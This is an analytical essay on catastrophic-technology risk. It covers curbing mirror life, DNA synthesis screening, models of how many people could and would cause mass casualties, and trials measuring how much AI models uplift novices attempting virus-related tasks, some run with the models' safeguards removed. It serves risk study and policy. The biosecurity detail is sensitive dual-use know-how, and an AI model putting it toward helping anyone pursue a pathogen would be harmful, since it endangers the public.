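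Success depends on how many domains need a defence, as well as how good each defence is. If there are ten ways to devastate civilization, and people have an independent 95% chance of developing adequate protection against each, the chance that they succeed in all ten is about 60%. Shulman's proposals might raise the figure for pandemics to nearly 100%, but that would raise the overall chance only to about 63%. Nuclear weapons, for example, would still need a separate defence.

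## The case for holding back only particular technologies

People do not need a defence against a technology that nobody develops. Some writers therefore hope that the world can hold back a few dangerous technologies without stopping science or monitoring everyone.

Bostrom rejects general relinquishment, which would end nearly all invention, but accepts limited curtailment, which means giving up only particularly dangerous lines of work.

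### What limited curtailment would involve

The nuclear example is laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium. Bostrom would forgo it, and ideally he would like enrichment technology to regress, so that enriching uranium became harder and more expensive.

In his biological examples, Bostrom would restrict who has access to a technology and leave the science itself alone. Laboratories use DNA synthesis machines to make DNA with whatever sequence they choose. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Researchers would still get their DNA, and the companies would see what each customer ordered. He would also discourage amateur genetic engineering, for instance by requiring licences.

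Vetting laboratory staff could help in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists can use it. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to cause a catastrophe, a group of 10,000 specialists would have about a 1% chance of including one, and vetting would lower that chance further. Once ten million people could use the technique, about ten of them would belong to the residual. Vetting therefore gives time to prepare other measures, and Bostrom claims only this benefit for it.

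### Mapping technologies in advance

Ćirković goes further and proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone invents them. Like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, the map would show which inventions depend on which others. Analysts would mark the dangerous branches, and governments could then suppress research along them.

Ćirković argues that innovation is itself semi-anarchic, since nobody directs it, and that making it less random would reduce the danger at its source, before any policing was necessary. Preventive policing and global governance deal with a technology only after it has arrived or come into view. Ćirković is a little unfair to Bostrom, who gives the balls in his urn textures and elastic bands because people can sometimes see what is coming. But Bostrom does not propose searching for it systematically.

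Ćirković argues against the objection that the space of possible technologies is far too large to map. He compares the task to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about the tens of thousands of parts might despair, but a mechanic manages with a rough mental picture of which groups of parts do what. He thinks a similar picture of technologies is possible because engineers develop them in steps that they can explain, usually from neighbouring technologies. He points to forecasting methods that already combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations. He also lists eminent people who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said this of flying from New York to Paris, and concludes that sceptics have the burden of proof.

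That last step is weak. Some supposedly impossible projects succeeded, but others failed, and a government that relies on the map needs to know how accurate it is. Suppose there are 10,000 lines of research, of which five lead to black balls. If analysts spot each black ball with 90% probability and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless lines, they will flag about 100 harmless lines along with four or five dangerous ones, and have a 41% chance of missing at least one black ball. Such a map would help the government decide where to look more closely, but would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

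Acting at the source also requires enforcement, because somebody has to check that laboratories obey, but it means watching thousands of specialists instead of eight billion people.

### Mirror life

The most advanced attempt to hold back a particular technology concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would take the opposite form. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in ten to thirty years.

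In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to do themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror-image ones. Experiments support part of this argument, since mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not be able to eat them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

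Adamala and colleagues also considered possible defenses against mirror bacteria. Scientists could develop mirror antibiotics, resistant crops, and mirror viruses that attack the bacteria. But they expect these to protect only a fraction of what is at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems while the bacteria spread and evolved.

Designers might instead make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and laboratory accidents happen even at high levels of containment. Even a perfect safeguard would not protect against misuse, because other people could build a version without it.

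The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules might work as long-lasting medicines, but chemists can already produce these molecules without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would let research on individual mirror molecules continue, with controls on a few components that would bring scientists much closer to building a whole organism.

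In Bostrom's terms, mirror life could have been a Type-0 vulnerability, in which well-meaning scientists go ahead because they underestimate the harm. It could still become a Type-1 vulnerability if the work becomes easy enough for a small malicious group to do.

### How strong the case against mirror life is

Some biologists doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He is also unconvinced by a warning issued so long before any threat. Mirror bacteria would be unable to use much of the world's food, but the scientists who issued the warning think many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough nutrients that they could use.

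The evidence on immunity is weaker than the warning's tone might suggest. Ireland (2026, *Danger in the mirror*) reports simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work, but finds it less certain that the bacteria would escape immune defences. The sugars that immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders already occur in both mirror-image forms across different species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says that scientists could check this in an ordinary laboratory without making anything dangerous. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings.

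Restraint can be reasonable even if Ellington is probably right. Suppose he has a 95% chance of being right, and that if he is wrong, a mirror bacterium has a 20% chance of escaping and killing 15% of humanity. Creating it would then kill about twelve million people in expectation, to produce molecules that chemists can make in other ways.

The same arithmetic would be much less persuasive for a technology with large benefits. Evans (2025) argues that permanently banning such a technology could do harm, and that precaution should mean a middle course between permission and prohibition rather than a halt to science. Participants at a British expert roundtable warned that banning everything called "mirror life" could end useful work on medicines and materials (UK government, 2025). Adamala and colleagues avoid most of this objection because they would ban only the organism and a few steps towards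 it, and would reconsider if the evidence changed.

### What funders, scientists and governments have decided

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells. European and Chinese funders also backed related projects.

As far as anyone has reported, that work has since stopped. Two signatories of the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. In 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still reported no known research group working on it.

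Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has taken a weaker step. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists such work among research that needs careful management. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines well before the technology is feasible. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report, promises only to work with experts to understand mirror biology.

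These are recommendations and funding choices, not laws. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on research that would lead directly to mirror life, though he considers such a moratorium a simple request. Deciding what else to restrict is harder. Fady would prefer that nobody make one disputed component of a mirror cell, but he could accept its use in manufacturing if its makers never put it into a living or synthetic cell.

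### Recognizing the danger early enough

In 1980 David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can easily redirect it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widely used that redirecting it is difficult and expensive. Bostrom cites Collingridge when he admits that differential development is hard to do correctly.

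Mirror life shows that a dangerous technology can be recognized early, and also how easily people ignore the warning. A group of scientists wrote in Science in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and urged anyone who wanted to make them to consider the matter in detail first. In 2019 the National Science Foundation funded an attempt to make them. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in the same year the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to research biosecurity risks, including mirror life, after somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into them. The full analysis took another five years. A map of technologies might have prompted it sooner, but in 1992 nobody had both the money and the motive to follow up.

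Mirror life is also an unusually favourable case for restraint. Scientists could infer much of the danger from biology they already knew, and no industry depends on mirror bacteria, so little would be lost by giving them up. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) therefore call this a rare opportunity in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*.

It may still be hard to know when voluntary restraint is no longer enough. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that there are few reliable early signs, and that defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They conclude that governments should start slow work such as treaties and legislation now. Waiting for better evidence would be sensible for most technologies, but decisive evidence about mirror life might come only from the disaster that governments are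 trying to prevent.

### DNA synthesis, where control came late

DNA synthesis illustrates the other half of the dilemma, because any control now has to fit around an established industry. Scientists have made DNA artificially for decades, many laboratories order it online, and some make it on site with benchtop machines.

On 5 November 2026 the US government published a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, amid concern that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which have to verify customers' identities and check orders for risky sequences. Screening was previously voluntary. The government will phase in the requirement over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

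This is close to Bostrom's monitored service, but it has large gaps:

- It covers only federally funded researchers, and only in the United States.
- It applies to new benchtop machines. The government encourages makers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it.
- Suppliers have to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units in which biologists measure DNA. Esvelt regards this as a loophole, although he welcomes the policy.
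- The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to do much of the work quickly, without a sufficient dedicated budget.

Congress could extend the DNA screening rules beyond federal grantees. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in January by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. Gene synthesis companies would have to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In November, NTI was still urging Congress to close this gap with existing text, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Britain has only guidance, and its government plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to make it legally binding.

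The rules could spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Partial screening leaves a good deal of risk. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those identified dangerous sequences correctly, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still get through 28% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers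 uncertain.

Another weakness of screening is that it mostly looks for known dangers. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight triggered by particular sequences or organisms fits badly with new kinds of engineered cell, and should depend more on what a system can do. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

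### Whether naming a danger spreads it

Persuading people to avoid a technology usually requires telling them why it is dangerous, a problem Szilard faced with the nuclear chain reaction. A public list of black-ball technologies would help anyone looking for one, while a secret list would be safer but could not warn the thousands of researchers who might discover one by accident.

The researchers who warned about mirror life judged that staying silent was worse than speaking out. They published a 300-page technical report along with the article in Science. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* relays the report's conclusion that if nobody raised serious concerns, well-intentioned research would probably create mirror life eventually. *Biological risk from the mirror world* also argues, more briefly, that people can avoid the threat only if they have common knowledge of it.

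Publishing the warning carried some risk. In the same Noema article, the geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, says that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published research. But the idea had been public since 1992, and a person who started would still be far from finishing. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than the usual estimate of more than ten years. While the work remains that difficult, a warning mainly reaches scientists and funders who do not want to destroy the world. Publishing the recipe for easy nukes would be much harder to justify, because a reader could act on it immediately.

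The two cases suggest, as a rule of thumb, that openness does more good when well-meaning people are the most likely to cause the disaster and malicious people lack the means. That balance can change, so it may be right to announce a danger early and later withhold the details of a particular step. Monrad and colleagues take a similar approach to DNA screening, in which everyone can know that suppliers check orders without knowing where the checks are weakest.

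### Restraint under rivalry

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror life with nuclear weapons, which governments tried to control only after one country had built and used them. By then many states saw an advantage in having their own. Mirror bacteria do not yet exist, and they appear to offer no comparable advantage.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because states did agree to give them up. An international convention has banned them since the 1970s, but the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them, and so did South Africa in the 1980s. The convention has no inspectorate to check compliance. Breaches may be continuing. The British government, working with four European partners, concluded that Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine, and has presented this as a violation of the convention.

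The halt to mirror life research has held so far, but the Soviet Union broke its promise on biological weapons. Much of the difference is in what a state could gain by cheating. A state might hope to aim an ordinary pathogen at an enemy and vaccinate its own troops. A mirror bacterium could infect the people, livestock and crops of the country that released it, so a government that believes the warning about mirror life has a selfish reason to heed it. The halt has also been easier to keep, because scientists have held back for about two years from something that nobody can yet do, whereas Soviet leaders had a working weapons programme and a powerful rival.

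Self-interest restrains leaders only as long as they accept the science. Kalra and colleagues expect that some leaders might reject the warning, trust their ability to control the organism, or believe that it could serve as a weapon. Suspicion alone could start a race, since one country's defensive research can look like preparation for attack. They consider secrecy infeasible and destabilizing, and they want the United States to work openly with China in particular. They also recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are developing it. That makes sense because a second mirror organism would not protect against the first.

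Groups other than states could also break the agreement. The UN board warns that progress on mirror molecules could reduce the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might try. Suppose that 50 groups could do it, and that each has a 0.1% chance of trying in any year. The chance that nobody tries for 20 years is about 37%. If cheaper methods let 500 groups do it, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Voluntary restraint by today's scientists would then matter much less than how many other people could create mirror life and how many of them wanted to.

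## How many people could and would cause mass destruction

In a Type-1 vulnerability, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. How dangerous that is depends on how many people are able to do it and how many of those would. Let N be the number of capable people, p the share of them who would try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is Nps. If people act independently, the chance of at least one is about

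1 − exp(−Nps).

Suppose that every attempt succeeds (s = 1) and that one capable person in a million tries each year. If 10,000 people are capable, the world can expect 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If 10 million people are capable, and they are no more malicious, it can expect ten a year, and the chance of a year without any is about one in 22,000.

Accidents can add to p. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which 500 people each have a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that somebody presses one within the decade is about 99%. Each person's error rate is roughly one in a thousand a year, a thousand times the rate of malice in the example above. But a real weapon takes many deliberate steps, and hardly anyone would complete them all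 by mistake. Accidents are more likely in laboratories that already do dangerous research.

The number of steps also affects who is most likely to carry out an attack. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that all have to succeed. When the chain is long, the most likely attacker is a powerful actor such as a state, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely attackers. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, an amateur has a 50% chance, and a hundred amateurs try for every state. States then carry out between three and four times as many successful attacks as amateurs if there are ten steps, but amateurs carry out seventeen times as many as states if there are only three.

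### Estimates of who could and who would

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates these quantities for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. His central figures, before any further help from AI, are:

| Group | People who could afford it | Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | Would try in a given year, per million |
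|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 |

After allowing for practical obstacles and the police, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people are capable of such an attack, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. He puts the chance that one causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths at 0.15% per year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six experts and five forecasters with outstanding records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.1%. Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, about a five-hundredth of the number that would count as civilizational devastation.

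These rates look much lower than Bostrom's suggestion that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual because Righetti counts attempts per year, while Bostrom counts people. If each member of the residual makes one attempt in thirty years, one person in a million works out to about 0.03 attempts per million per year, the table's figure for graduates.

The willing share may be higher or lower among capable people than in the whole population. Long training probably filters out many people who are too disturbed or impulsive to finish it, and those who finish have careers to lose. But someone who wants to kill millions may train for that purpose, and a group with the same aim may recruit scientists. People also tend to choose weapons they know how to use, which might be why biologists have the highest rate in the table. In a scenario where AI makes the work much easier,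 Righetti doubles the rates for the two less trained groups, so p can rise along with N and s.

Bostrom gives another reason to expect p to rise. Hatred, revenge, extortion and delusion might each lead somebody to destroy a city, and once one person had done it, the idea would occur to everyone with such a motive.

Difficulty reduces p because people give up. Righetti estimates from past plots and expert surveys that, of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, 32% would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. By these estimates, cutting the time needed to make a weapon from a year to three months would quadruple the number who last long enough to finish.

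Needing accomplices reduces p further. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among eight billion people at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity. But if a project takes several people, they must all want roughly the same thing, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. They find three plausible: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and the view that ending all life is the way to end suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third.

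### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first promised to avert the apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided to bring it about. The turning point seems to have been a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. The cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium and sent members to Serbia to research earthquake machines.

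Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme was more serious. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology, and the cult released biological material around Tokyo several times, with no known injuries or deaths. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and Bleek thinks it would have struggled with the later stages too. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. In 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed thirteen people.

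Al-Qaeda had far less money for its programme, which began in 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then one of the group's leaders, wrote that they "only became aware" of how powerful such weapons were because their enemies kept expressing concern about them. This is an unusually clear example of an information hazard. The first scientist al-Qaeda recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. The invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory, and when the successor later asked for help at an Indonesian institute, the man he approached refused.

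Both groups had the motive and failed for lack of ability, but their failures are only partly reassuring. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be more competent. Repeated failure also did not discourage the cult. Nobody knows how far al-Qaeda would have got without the invasion. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, considered its efforts methodical and professional.

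### Why the record fits two opposite explanations

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an online essay, says that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss project, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years, yet researchers had misused them on a large scale only once, in the American anthrax letters of 2001.

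That single case gives a rough estimate of p. If about 150,000 biologists had the relevant skills throughout the last thirty years, one attack amounts to 0.2 attacks per million biologists per year, close to the 0.3 in the table. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 1.2 per million. The attack killed five people, and some of the letters advised the recipient to take penicillin, so their author may not have wanted mass death.

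We can estimate only the product of N, p and s from the record of successful attacks. Suppose the record suggests 0.01 successes a year. There might be 100,000 capable people who would always succeed, of whom one in ten million tries each year. Or there might be ten million people with some ability, of whom one in a million tries each year, with a 0.1% chance of success. If a new invention made every attempt succeed, there would still be one successful attack a century in the first case, but ten a year in the second. People who agree on the past rate of successful attacks can therefore disagree a thousandfold about the rate after the invention.

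### Sotos's model of how long civilization lasts

John Sotos applies similar arithmetic to the survival of whole civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He wanted to estimate how long civilizations that can communicate across space are likely to last. In his model, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The median survival time is then about

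0.7 / (E × P).

To estimate E, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetics, and found about 180,000. If all of them could end civilization and P were one in a million, the median survival time would be about four years. If P were one in a hundred million, it would be about 390 years. Sotos concludes that human civilization's median survival time is decades to centuries, even if people are fairly peaceful.

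As far as anyone knows, those 180,000 people cannot end civilization today. If they had had that ability for the last twenty years, with P at one in a million, the chance of civilization surviving until now would have been under 3%. The model is better treated as a warning about what would happen if the ability spread that widely. It also keeps E and P constant, although a failed or partly successful attack would presumably lead governments to restrict the technology and build defences.

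### Deriving the 5–10% estimate

Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5% or 10% of Type-1 risk, and a short formula gives the same result. Let R be the size of the residual and M the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with some future weapon, where each order of magnitude of M is about equally likely.

In a Type-1 vulnerability the residual is, by definition, large enough to make devastation extremely likely, so M must lie below R. Suppose that it could lie anywhere in the k tenfold ranges below R. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if M is between R/2 and R. On a logarithmic scale that interval has a length of log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, so the share of the risk removed is

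0.30 / k.

Bostrom's range corresponds to k between three and six. If R is 8,000 and M could be as low as one, k is 3.9 and the share is about 8%.

The result depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Bostrom offers only as a reasonable guess. Weapons that kill a million people per attack may be much easier to stumble on than weapons that kill a billion. If each tenfold range of M were twice as likely as the range below it, halving the residual would remove 15–17% of the risk.

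In other cases, halving the residual would not prevent mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that a new weapon might be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, would take 1,200 attackers in the mildest of these cases and 120 in the next. If all 8,000 members of the residual acted and succeeded, halving their number to 4,000 would still leave enough attackers in all five cases. Keeping the death toll below 15% would require a cut of more than 85% in the mildest case and more than 98% in the next.

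The derivation also leaves out time. In Sotos's formula, halving P doubles the median survival time, whatever the size of E. That extra time could be valuable if people used it to develop protection or better governance. Motives also matter more while few people are capable. If a single attack is enough and the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year, halving p reduces the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. If the expected number is ten a year, halving p only reduces the risk from near certainty to 99.3%.

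### Changing people's motives

Bostrom doubts that anyone could reduce the number of people willing to cause mass destruction enough to matter for most Type-1 vulnerabilities, short of re-engineering human nature worldwide. He makes an exception for vetting laboratory staff early on. Where one attacker could devastate civilization, the number of willing people would have to fall to zero.

Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments have to change. Bostrom observes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b vulnerabilities, more altruism would help only a little. If it raised the saving needed to tempt half the world into the harmful choice from 1% of income to 2%, it would prevent disaster only where the actual saving was between 1% and 2%.

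Kallenborn and Ackerman think understanding motives can still help the police work out which groups to watch and which weapons those groups would reject. The radical environmental group RISE, for example, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened people, so a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable would have been useless to it. Ćirković adds that the members of the residual change all the time, and he wants researchers to study which experiences, perhaps including repression, bring people into it.

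### The missing trend

Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, partly because he has not seen data that show it. People in the technology industry warn about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but when he wrote in 2018, Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than somebody could 2,000 years ago.

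Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had not found any strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. This is a fair point about stolen weapons, but it does not show a trend in the damage small actors do.

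On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, or more than 150 each, and no terrorist attack since has killed as many. This is only weak evidence that attackers have not become more capable, because the worst attacks are rare. If the danger had stayed the same every year from 1970 to 2025, there would still be a 57% chance of the worst attack falling in 2001 or earlier. The number of deaths also depends on policing, so attackers could have become more capable while prevention improved at the same rate.

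Hanson's challenge is a good reply to the claim that the danger has been growing steadily, but a much weaker one to Bostrom, whose main example is a sudden discovery. In the easy nukes scenario, a chart of deaths per attacker would have looked ordinary until somebody published the method that uses glass and a battery.

Suppose a person initially assigns a 20% probability to a danger that grows gradually, 20% to one that arrives suddenly, and 60% to neither. If a gradual danger would have had an 80% chance of producing a visible trend by now, seeing no trend should reduce the first probability to about 5%. But the probability of a sudden danger should rise slightly, to 24%, because a sudden danger, like no danger, would produce no visible trend. The total probability of danger falls from 40% to 29%.

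A long run without a black ball is similarly limited evidence that none exists. If the yearly chance of drawing one were 1%, there would be a 45% chance of going eighty years without one, but a 63% chance of drawing one in the next century. The historical record therefore cannot rule out a black ball, though this is not positive evidence that one exists.

### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

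N is the easiest quantity in the model to estimate, because governments count graduates. Righetti gives a low rating to the evidence on laboratory success and on the wish to cause an epidemic, and reports that experts disagree about both. Trials in which people with little training attempt harmless laboratory work could improve estimates of s.

Counting serious attempts, including those that failed or that police stopped, would best distinguish the two explanations of the record. Among 20 million graduates, a yearly p of 0.01 per million would produce about one attempt in five years, while a p of one per million would produce about a hundred in the same period. Even a rough count could be enough to tell these rates apart. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data.

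Such a count could still mislead, because people who think they can't make a weapon rarely try. The number of attempts today might be low because few people are murderous, or because few murderous people expect to succeed. For a weapon that nobody has invented, N and s are also unknown, and no survey of graduates or past plots can measure them.

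## Whether AI makes biological attack easier faster than it helps defenders

Bostrom names biology as the field most likely to give many people the means of mass destruction. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus and start an epidemic, not counting any further help from AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available tools.

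General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain biology and help users work out why an experiment failed, which could increase the number of people capable of a biological attack. Biological design tools, which researchers train on data such as genetic sequences, could help an expert design a pathogen worse than existing ones. Automated laboratories could replace the manual skill that novices lack. Most of the direct evidence concerns general-purpose models.

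### Novices at a desk

The early trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the six other AI companies it reviewed.

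Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a larger study with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology problems. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

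One of the problem sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for the kind of practical advice a virologist might give a colleague whose experiment has gone wrong. Anthropic uses a version of the same test, and its score for a 2026 model appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Who took the test | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
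| Expert virologists without AI | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

The comparison with experts favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some participants were also not randomly assigned. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one long task, the models made no clear difference, which suggests that much of the models' value came from finding the right information.

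Even with AI, the novices were often wrong without knowing it. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. If a plan depended on five such answers, and their errors were independent, all five would be right about 2% of the time. But a person in a laboratory can learn from failed experiments and try again, so desk tests alone cannot establish how much the models help.

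### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

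Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the tasks, a statistical model estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but a much larger increase is unlikely.

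The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step, and the AI group learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But heavier use of the models did not predict success, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which may be because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

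*Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, adds little evidence. The developer of Beam, a new model, asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift. That conclusion is too firm for a small trial with one extreme result and no statistically significant difference between the models. Comparing two models also cannot establish how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

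### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the laboratory trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological attack. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire only by doing, like a cook's sense of when a sauce is ready. Better chatbots would not help much if a lack of this knowledge was the main obstacle in the trial, but if the main obstacle was the chatbots' bad advice, it may already be disappearing.

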